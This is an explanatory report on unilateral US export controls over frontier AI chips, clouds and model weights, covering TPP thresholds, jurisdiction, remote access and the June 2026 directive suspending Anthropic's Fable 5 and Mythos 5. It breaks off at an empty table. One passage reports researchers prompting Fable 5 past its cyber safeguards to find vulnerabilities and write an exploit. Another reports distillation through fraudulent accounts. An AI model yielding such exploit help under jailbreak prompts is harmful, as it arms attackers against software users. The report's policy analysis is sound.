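# Unilateral national controls on frontier AI compute and the gaps in their enforcement

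## What is frontier AI compute, and when is a control on it unilateral?

Frontier AI compute means the large clusters of advanced chips that companies need to train or run the most capable AI models. A unilateral control is a restriction that one state imposes by its own law, without the agreement of the states it affects. Since October 2022 the United States has built an elaborate set of such controls, chiefly against China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The controls mostly require a company to get a licence from BIS before it supplies certain items to certain places, parties or uses. But the chips end up in buildings all over the world, most of which other states police.

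### Chips, clusters, clouds and weights

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which hold a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts gradually as it processes training data. Most of the arithmetic consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, and an AI chip is a processor that performs a huge number of these steps in parallel. The best-known AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers designed to draw images and researchers adopted for neural networks around 2010–2012. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term "AI chip" for high-end data-centre processors, which excludes phone chips.

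Developers train frontier models on thousands of chips, joined by fast network links so that they work as a single machine, called a cluster. The chips are usually in one data centre because distance slows the traffic between them. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, reports that in June 2025 the Colossus cluster at Elon Musk's xAI held 150,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 of the newer GB200s. McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the computing power used for a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018.

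Many users of such chips rent them from a cloud provider, a company that runs data centres and rents out their capacity, instead of buying them. The customer opens an account, sends programs and data over a network and receives the results, while the chips stay in the data centre. This is called remote access when the customer and the chips are in different countries.

Training produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training, so some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell only access. Others publish them for anyone to download. Running a single copy takes far fewer chips than training the model.

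### Total processing performance

A law that restricts "advanced" chips needs a test that an exporter can apply to a particular product. The US test is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. The exporter adds up the scores of all the chip's processing units and, if the chip can work at several bit lengths, uses the highest result.

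NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the SXM version of the H100, the faster of the two on its product page. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut for networks in which many weights are zero, which NVIDIA (2022) said at the chip's launch doubles the speed. BIS counts the speed without the shortcut, which is 1,979 trillion. This already includes the factor of 2 in the TPP formula, so multiplying it by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit calculation gives the same result because the speed is halved and the bit length is doubled. A designer therefore cannot lower a chip's score just by moving the work to longer or shorter numbers.

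The October 2023 text sets its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is 3.3 times that. IFP's analysis, among others, says the H100 exceeds the limit almost tenfold, which is consistent with a second threshold of 1,600 for chips that are fast for their size. This second threshold applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 5.92 per square millimetre of chip, and the H100, at 814 square millimetres, has about 19.

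TPP can also be added up across chips. Under the US rules, licence applicants give the total TPP for each item in a shipment, according to CustomsMobile's copy, last checked in August 2026. Added up the same way, the H100s and H200s in Colossus had a total TPP of about 3.2 billion. Both models have the same TPP per chip because they use the same logic die (the silicon that does the calculating).

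An exporter can easily read TPP off a datasheet, but it measures a chip's theoretical peak, so it is a rougher guide to what the buyer can do with the chip. The H200's TPP is no higher than the H100's, yet its larger and faster memory makes it better at running trained models. Huawei's Ascend 910C comes close to the H100's specifications, but McGuire cites researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek who found that it performed only 60% as well.

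### Why compute is easier to restrict than algorithms

Algorithms are ideas that spread through published papers and the engineers who know them. Data and weights are files that can be copied at almost no cost without removing the original. Chips behave like ordinary goods, and Sastry and colleagues name four properties that follow from this or reinforce it. Large-scale computing is detectable because thousands of chips in a data centre draw a lot of power. It is excludable because a seller can refuse to hand over a physical object. It is quantifiable, as TPP illustrates. Its supply is also concentrated, with a small number of firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the most advanced lithography, the step that prints circuits on silicon.

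McGuire adds a strategic reason. He judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation, leaving computing hardware as the only input Washington can usefully withhold.

All four properties are strongest when a chip leaves the factory. Once it has passed through two resellers, its being a physical object helps with enforcement only if someone can inspect it in person. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls depend on several abilities they do not provide: checking who uses a chip after the sale and for what, noticing when it passes through a third country, and keeping a restricted user from getting the same computing power through the cloud or from a larger number of weaker chips. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, but power use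 alone cannot distinguish AI training from other workloads such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such a method would raise a false alarm.

Compute controls also have limited reach even when they work. Sastry and colleagues concede that a specialised model can be dangerous without much computing power, and that better algorithms reduce the power needed for a given result. The case for restricting compute therefore concerns the largest general-purpose models, and a threshold that captures them one year may miss them a few years later.

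### Where a state can act, and where the United States has acted

A state can intervene at any of six points between the factory and the user. The first is chipmaking equipment, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) covers. A control at this point limits another country's ability to make its own chips. The second is the finished chip, where the state licenses sales.

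A government can demand reports at the data centre. A US executive order of October 2023 required them for clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second (roughly 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed) with network links above 100 gigabits per second, until another order revoked it in January 2025. The 2023 order also required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, which is a control at the fourth point, the cloud account. Ansari notes that a customer turned away by one provider can divide the work among several others.

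Model weights are the fifth point. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Data is the last point and probably the hardest to control, because files are easy to copy and send. A state that acts further along this chain can rely less on inspecting goods and has to know more about what people are doing with them.

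US policy has moved along the chain too, with some sharp reversals:

- October 2022: BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips.
- October 2023: BIS tightened both controls and applied them to more countries, a change that Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* links to China's use of transshipment points.
- December 2024: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment.
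- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. In May, before companies had to comply, it announced that it would not enforce the scheme, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* recounts.
- April 2025: the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA had designed to stay within the limits. Three months later, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, it said it would license them after all.
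- September 2025: BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions on listed companies to foreign firms that they own by half or more. It suspended the rule in November, as Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) explains.
- December 2025: the administration announced that it would allow sales of the far stronger H200 to China. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* describes the rule that followed, under which BIS decides case by case.
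- November 2026: BIS issued a rule on remote access to chips in foreign data centres and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports.

### Unilateral and coordinated controls

Export controls on computers long predate those on AI compute, and states have often agreed on them first. The main forum is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which some forty states draw up common lists of arms and of civilian goods with military uses. They decide by consensus, and each member then writes the lists into its own law and issues its own licences. The US regulation in vLex's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* implemented the results of that year's meeting and changed the performance limits for high-speed computers.

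A few supplier countries can also adopt similar rules side by side, which is looser than sharing a common list but more coordinated than one state acting alone. Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports of chipmaking equipment under their own laws, and the Mondaq article on the October 2023 rules describes the American additions as an apparent attempt to match those restrictions. All of these controls are still unilateral toward China, which agreed to none of them. Calling a control unilateral therefore requires saying toward whom, since sellers can coordinate a control and still impose it on the buyer.

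When a country imposes a control alone, foreign competitors may make the sales that its own firms have to refuse. A member of Congress passed on this worry in comments on the 2022 rules, and the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared concerns about unilateral controls that create "an unlevel playing field for U.S. products and companies". Unilateral controls can also restrict imports. In 2025, according to IFP, Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20, so for a time the chip faced barriers from both the US and Chinese governments.

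### Making a rule and enforcing it

Coordination also determines who can physically enforce a control. International lawyers separate prescriptive jurisdiction, the power to make rules about conduct, from enforcement jurisdiction, the power to search, seize and arrest. A state's rules may cover some conduct abroad, such as that of its own citizens, though states disagree about how much. Its officers normally have no powers in another state without that state's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice drew this distinction in the *Lotus* case in 1927. It said that international law left states wide discretion to apply their laws to events abroad, but barred them from exercising power on another state's territory unless a rule permitted it.

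Suppose that a distributor in a third country lawfully buys a hundred servers full of H100s and then agrees to sell them to a company in Shanghai. US law forbids the resale without a licence, although both parties are foreign and the servers may never have been in the United States, because the EAR also cover certain foreign-made goods that depend on US technology or equipment. The United States can make this rule, but it cannot send BIS agents into the distributor's country to seize the servers or arrest the manager. Local customs officers could stop the shipment, but only if local law gives them grounds to, and the host government may have no such law or may not want to use it. The United States can still punish the distributor after the servers have reached Shanghai, if the distributor has assets, staff or suppliers that US authorities can reach.

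Parallel rules avoid this particular problem. When the Netherlands restricts a lithography machine, Dutch customs officers stand between the factory and the ship.

Remote access makes the distributor's case even harder. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a customer in a restricted country logs in and rents the computing power of an advanced US chip lawfully installed in an overseas data centre. The chip never moves, so even a cooperative host has no shipment to inspect at the port. Since November 2026, US rules have required a licence for some arrangements of this kind, but they give American officers no right to enter the data centre and inspect the customer records.

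## What can a state restrict on its own territory?

A government has enforcement powers at home that it lacks abroad. Its inspectors can enter a data centre, its courts can order a cloud provider to hand over customer records, and its police can arrest a manager who refuses. The United States has used these powers sparingly on frontier AI compute. Several of its domestic rules were proposed but never adopted. Its most forceful measure, a June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, lasted less than three weeks.

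### Permits, power and reports

Nobody can easily build a large cluster without official permission. The 2023 US order required a report for clusters of roughly 50,000 H100s or more. NVIDIA's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 50,000 chips would draw up to about 64 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site with that load needs a grid connection, a building permit and often an environmental review, and the authorities can attach conditions to each.

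The US government has recently used its control over land and permits to encourage data centre construction. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land to developers of AI data centres who met conditions on clean power and security. President Trump revoked that order in July and told agencies to speed up permits for data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand. Singapore, by contrast, stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of concerns about electricity and land. It resumed approvals in 2022 with stricter efficiency requirements.

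Some governments also require reports, because a permit reveals little about what the chips compute. The 2023 US order covered training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and clusters above a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that threshold would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at its theoretical peak, or 29 days at a more realistic 40% of peak. In September 2024, BIS proposed quarterly reports on both clusters and training runs, but Trump revoked the underlying order four months later and the proposal appears to have lapsed.

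The European Union's AI Act still requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once the training of a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations. The duty applies to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the training took place. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

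Developers and operators report on their own compute, but a state can check these reports on its own territory. Officials can compare the declared number of chips with customs records and electricity bills, then send inspectors to count the chips.

### Cloud customers and data

The 2023 order left the details of identity checks on cloud customers to BIS, which proposed them in January 2024. US providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses, verify the identity of foreign customers, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. The reporting duty came from the 2023 order and ended when that order was revoked. The identity checks come from an order Trump signed in January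 2021, so BIS could still revive them.

The proposal was meant to cover an activity that export controls had not. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had long advised that "providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. A provider could therefore rent a customer the computing power of chips that the customer could not buy. BIS departed from this advice in November 2026 for foreign data centres that serve barred companies. However, identity checks can miss a front company, because its papers can be genuine.

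Governments also restrict the export of data. Since April 2025 the US Justice Department has limited transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and to people and companies tied to them. The limits apply above set volumes, such as genomic data on more than 100 people, biometric identifiers of more than 1,000, or health or financial records of more than 10,000. The rule covers such data even when it is anonymised or encrypted. Companies may not sell the data to the listed countries. They may sign supplier, employment and investment contracts that give access to it only if they meet federal security requirements, and they may not sign such contracts for bulk genomic data.

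China's controls are broader. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both passed in 2021, and later regulations require a company to get a government security assessment before it exports "important data", which regulators define sector by sector, or personal information on more than a million people. The Data Security Law also forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or police force without official approval, which makes it harder for US investigators to trace a diverted chip.

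Data rules don't have much effect on frontier models. Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, which anyone can copy from anywhere. The rules probably matter more for specialised models that learn from genomes or medical records, because a few institutions hold most of that data.

### The June 2026 directive

A government can also restrict who uses a finished model. Italy did this by location in 2023, when its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that Italian developers' coding output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools to bypass such blocks rose. In 2026 the US government tried to restrict access by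 nationality.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive security work, with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

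At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company immediately needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Within hours Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer, American or foreign, but its other models stayed online.

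Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, in which the government privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a regulation normally requires. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had used the same tool to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

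David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found a few minor flaws, all previously known. The company later ran the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the one exploit.

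That is a company's account of its own product, but the public evidence on the other side is thin. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the government makes its own assessments, and pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says that researchers from the same centre tested its safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, since a strong safeguard can still have a weakness.

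According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), on 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5 only, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
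|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release | General public | Small group of security partners |
| 12 June | Licence requirement | None | None |
| 26 June | Partial exemption | None | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 30 June | Controls withdrawn | None until the next day | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Service resumes | Users worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks on wider access under way |

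In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also agreed to work with the government on the release of future models and to report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter as quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Around the same time, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

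### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (the statute behind the EAR), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the EAR themselves, allows BIS to require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave that concern a factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to require a licence for every foreign person.

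A harder problem for the government is that the users had not received a copy of either model. US law does treat some disclosures inside the country as exports. If a company in Seattle shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa, it has made a *deemed export* to India, even though the code has not left the building. The rule does not cover disclosures to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

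A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to find one here. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release. Mondaq notes that BIS also issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that put remote use of cloud software outside the export rules. According to WilmerHale, BIS had also pressed Congress for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over remote access. That suggests officials doubted they already had this authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by November.

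Rozenshtein finds the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face, but he thinks much depends on what Commerce was controlling. The weights fit the definition of technology best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect the company's foreign staff but hardly any customers. The model's answers could also count as technology if they contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify blocking all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers, which was the point in dispute.

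Commerce could also argue that anyone with enough access can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from its machine-readable version, yet the EAR do not treat giving a foreigner the machine-readable version as a deemed export. The analogy is imperfect because someone who trains on a model's outputs never recovers its weights. That makes it even harder to say that Anthropic released the weights, although the copier may end up with most of what Commerce wanted to protect.

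No court has decided the matter. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access had returned. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had also challenged the procedure in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asking whether Commerce had completed the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler answered in July that "is informed" letters need no interagency review. That may be right about the letters, but it does not settle what the Act requires when Commerce relies on its emerging-technology provision.

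BIS has since loosened its published rules. In November 2026 it deleted the control on model weights introduced with the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The remaining scheme is voluntary. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part.

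### Sorting users by nationality

Anthropic switched the models off for Americans too because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A provider can usually see a customer's internet address and billing country, but neither establishes citizenship. If two French engineers work in the same Boston office, the one with permanent residence counts as domestic, while the one on a temporary visa is a foreign person.

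Business use makes this much worse. Many companies connect their own software to a model, so the prompts come from a program rather than a logged-in person. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points to internal tools and autonomous agents that pass requests to a model on behalf of employees and contractors. Anthropic could not have sorted such requests even with a passport on file for every account holder, so the customer would have had to do it.

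The exemption of 26 June avoided the problem by no longer using nationality as the test. Lutnick approved organisations by name and allowed their foreign employees the same access as their other staff. Anthropic had adopted a similar rule of its own in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies more than 50% owned by entities in China and other countries it considers adversarial, as Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* describes. Ownership changes slowly and is often documented, so a seller can check it when signing a contract. With a few months' warning, Anthropic could presumably also have asked individual users for identity documents, as banks do, but it had only a few hours.

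### Published weights and distillation

Even a perfectly enforced domestic rule cannot reach published weights or foreign developers. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people in other countries hold copies that no order can recall. The AI Diffusion Rule covered only unpublished weights. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5 on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so Lutnick could not have shut it off by writing to a company in California.

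A competitor can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In *distillation*, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of prompts, records the answers, and trains its own model to predict those answers word by word. The second model picks up some of the first one's skills for much less than developing them from scratch would cost. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

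The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, one of the companies affected. It reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could plausibly produce, so the provider has to spot the pattern across accounts. Anthropic did not sell its services in China at the time, so the developers had already got past one set of restrictions. The figures measure how much text the developers took, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much it improved their models, because they also do substantial research of their own.

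A licence requirement does little to stop customers who already lie about who they are, but it gives the provider a stronger reason to look for them, because missing an account could then lead to a penalty as well as the loss of a secret.

### Leakage and relocation

Developers can also take the work somewhere else. *Leakage* is the share of an activity restricted in one country that reappears in another:

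leakage = activity that resumes abroad ÷ activity that stops at home

Suppose that a new rule stops 100 units of training a year in one country and that developers resume 40 of those units abroad. Leakage is 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4, and the world total falls by 60. Only work that moved because of the rule should count. If developers had already planned to move 15 of the 40 units for other reasons, the rule stopped only 85 units and drove 25 abroad, so leakage is 25 ÷ 85, or about 0.29.

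A leakage of 0.4 makes the rule look more effective than it is if the 40 units that moved abroad include the most dangerous projects. It also doesn't account for the home government's inability to inspect any of the work that left. A rule can therefore reduce the total amount of training while making the remaining training harder to monitor.

Singapore offers some evidence that strict rules drive work abroad. While it was refusing new data centres, developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait, which became one of the largest data-centre hubs in Southeast Asia within a few years. Johor also had cheaper land and more available power, so some of that growth would have come anyway. The Singapore case mostly concerns ordinary cloud services, and nobody appears to have measured how much AI training moves abroad in response to strict rules.

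Frontier developers are usually said to be harder to move than ordinary data centres, because their clusters, power supply, staff and capital tie them to a place. These ties vary in strength. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in its dataset, which covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI clusters. A company will not abandon a cluster worth billions of dollars to avoid a reporting requirement. But chips become outdated within a few years, and xAI says it built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days. Existing clusters therefore tie this year's training to a place much more strongly than the next generation's.

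Electricity supply, by contrast, gives developers a reason to build abroad. A new grid connection in the United States can take years, while Gulf states offer both electricity and money. OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, when no strict domestic rule was pushing them out. Capital can also move abroad, but American investors and their lawyers remain subject to American courts wherever the money goes.

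Staff are probably a company's strongest tie to a country. Experienced researchers are scarce and tend to live near each other, and moving a company means persuading hundreds of them to emigrate. A deemed-export rule weakens this tie, because researchers who cannot work on a frontier model in San Francisco have a good reason to join a company that will let them do so in London or Beijing. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting control on weights would make it very hard for US developers to recruit the foreign talent they depend on. In June 2026 the rule also threatened to lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the flaw.

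However, developers can move their computing without moving their staff. Engineers in California can run a training job in Johor over a network. A rule about data centres, such as Singapore's pause, is therefore easy to escape by building elsewhere. A rule that binds the developer as a company is harder to escape, because the whole firm would have to leave. A rule tied to a market that developers want, like the EU's notification duty, is the hardest to escape, though a company can still stay out of that market.

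The United States can also use export controls on chips to restrict a developer that wants to move abroad, an option Singapore never had. The developer's new cluster needs advanced chips, and nearly all of them fall under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send such chips to Malaysia, Singapore and several other popular locations, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting requirements. An American developer can therefore move its training to Johor without a licence if it reports to the US government.

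## How does a national rule follow a chip abroad?

An exporter now needs a US licence to send advanced chips to Johor, even if the chips come from a Taiwanese factory and the exporter has never done business in the United States. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to the item itself, so anyone who ships, resells or hands over an item that is "subject to the EAR" has to follow them, in any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* adds that an item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. An exporter therefore has to work out first whether the EAR cover the chip, and then whether the sale needs a licence.

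### When US law covers a foreign-made chip

The simplest basis for jurisdiction over a chip is its location or origin. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover all items in the United States, including those in transit between two other countries, and all US-origin items wherever they are. A chip made in Arizona is therefore still covered after being resold five times in Asia.

The next ground is American content. A foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if the controlled US parts and software in it exceed a minimum share of its value, called the *de minimis* level:

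US share = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the finished product

A foreign-made product is generally subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if controlled US parts make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% if it is going to a country under the strictest embargoes, such as Iran or North Korea. If a European company builds a $200,000 server with $40,000 of controlled US parts, the share is 20%, so under this rule the server is subject to the EAR when shipped to Iran but not when shipped to Brazil. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, a US part generally counts only if it would itself be restricted for that destination, so the same server's share can vary by destination. For a few products, including some chipmaking machines, any controlled US content is enough.

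The foreign direct product rule covers a chip that neither ground reaches, such as one that a Taiwanese factory makes without American parts, because of how the factory made it. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that US law can therefore apply to a thing made entirely abroad that has no US content and never enters the country. A chip can meet the rule's test in two ways. It may be the direct product of specified US technology or software, such as circuit-design programs, or it may come from a plant, or a major piece of equipment in a plant, that is itself the direct product of such technology. The leading foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) use American design software and machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so practically every advanced chip meets the test.

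On its own, this test would cover a large part of the world's electronics. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore limits each version of the rule to certain products, and most versions also to certain destinations or buyers. Its *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) lists the versions. The national-security version covers products made with technology that a US company may export only after the recipient gives a written assurance about its use. BIS later wrote a version for Huawei, and then two for Russia and Belarus, which it announced less than 24 hours after Russian troops entered Ukraine, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*.

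The version for advanced computing dates from October 2022 and covers chips above the performance thresholds and the computers that contain them. At first it applied only to items going to China or to certain Chinese parties, but BIS widened it in 2023 and made it worldwide in January 2025 in the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS rescinded most of that framework in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that BIS wants to keep its jurisdiction over chips built into foreign-made products. Otherwise a manufacturer could put Taiwanese chips into a Malaysian server and argue that the server had no US content to count.

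### Destination, end user and end use

Once US law covers a chip, any one of three triggers creates a licence requirement.

The destination trigger for advanced AI chips applies to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, to a longer list of countries that raise security or missile concerns, and, since 19 November 2026, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It does not apply to a sale to a German company in Germany. How BIS treats an application also depends on the country. It presumes refusal for most sales to arms-embargoed countries, but reviews some weaker chips going to China case by case. It presumes approval for most of the other countries on the longer list, and decides case by case for the five newly added countries.

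The end-user trigger depends on the company. A supplier needs a licence for a party on the Entity List, as that party's entry specifies. For advanced chips, it also needs one for any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. This headquarters test is necessary because a Chinese company's subsidiary in Jakarta is an Indonesian company under Indonesian law, and a rule about shipments to China would not cover shipments to it.

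BIS introduced the test in November 2023, but the AI Diffusion Rule moved part of it elsewhere in the regulations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains. When BIS then said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, companies could reasonably wonder whether the test still applied. BIS did not confirm that it did until 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A defendant accused of an illegal sale during the year this central rule was in doubt would surely raise that uncertainty.

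The end-use trigger depends on what the buyer will do with the item. For example, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that an item is for certain supercomputers or weapons, or for a foreign data centre that rents a large amount of computing power to barred companies. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that such a use is highly probable. Officials can infer knowledge when a supplier deliberately avoids the facts, so failing to ask doesn't necessarily protect it.

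### From Taiwan to Indonesia

Suppose a foundry in Taiwan uses American tools to make an AI chip with the H100's TPP of 15,832. A company in Malaysia packages the chip and builds it into servers, and a trader in Singapore sells the servers to a data centre in Indonesia. No American company takes part in any of these sales.

In Taiwan, the chip is subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule because of the tools used to make it, so the foundry has to comply. Under a January 2025 rule, the foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip, as this one is, unless one of several listed kinds of evidence shows otherwise. Since November 2026, it has also needed a licence to send such a chip anywhere if the designer is neither approved nor authorised under the BIS rules, according to the National Law Review. Even if the designer qualifies, the destination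 is a problem because Malaysia is one of the five countries. The foundry can probably use a licence exception for advanced computing manufacturing, which BIS kept so that companies can continue sending chips abroad for production steps like this one.

In Malaysia, a packager mounts the chip next to its memory, and a factory installs the packaged chip in a server. The chip is still subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) inside the server. Whoever ships the server now needs a licence for the destination, whether it goes to Singapore or straight to Jakarta. The manufacturing exception would not normally cover this shipment, because the goods are finished and going to a user.

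A trader in Singapore may never touch the servers, which can fly from Penang to Jakarta while the invoices go through Singapore. He still takes part in supplying a controlled item, and a licence application must name him along with the other parties. He is also best placed to find out who will use the servers because, unlike the foundry, he knows the customer.

**Indonesia.** The outcome depends on who runs the data centre:

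| Operator of the data centre | What triggers a licence | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
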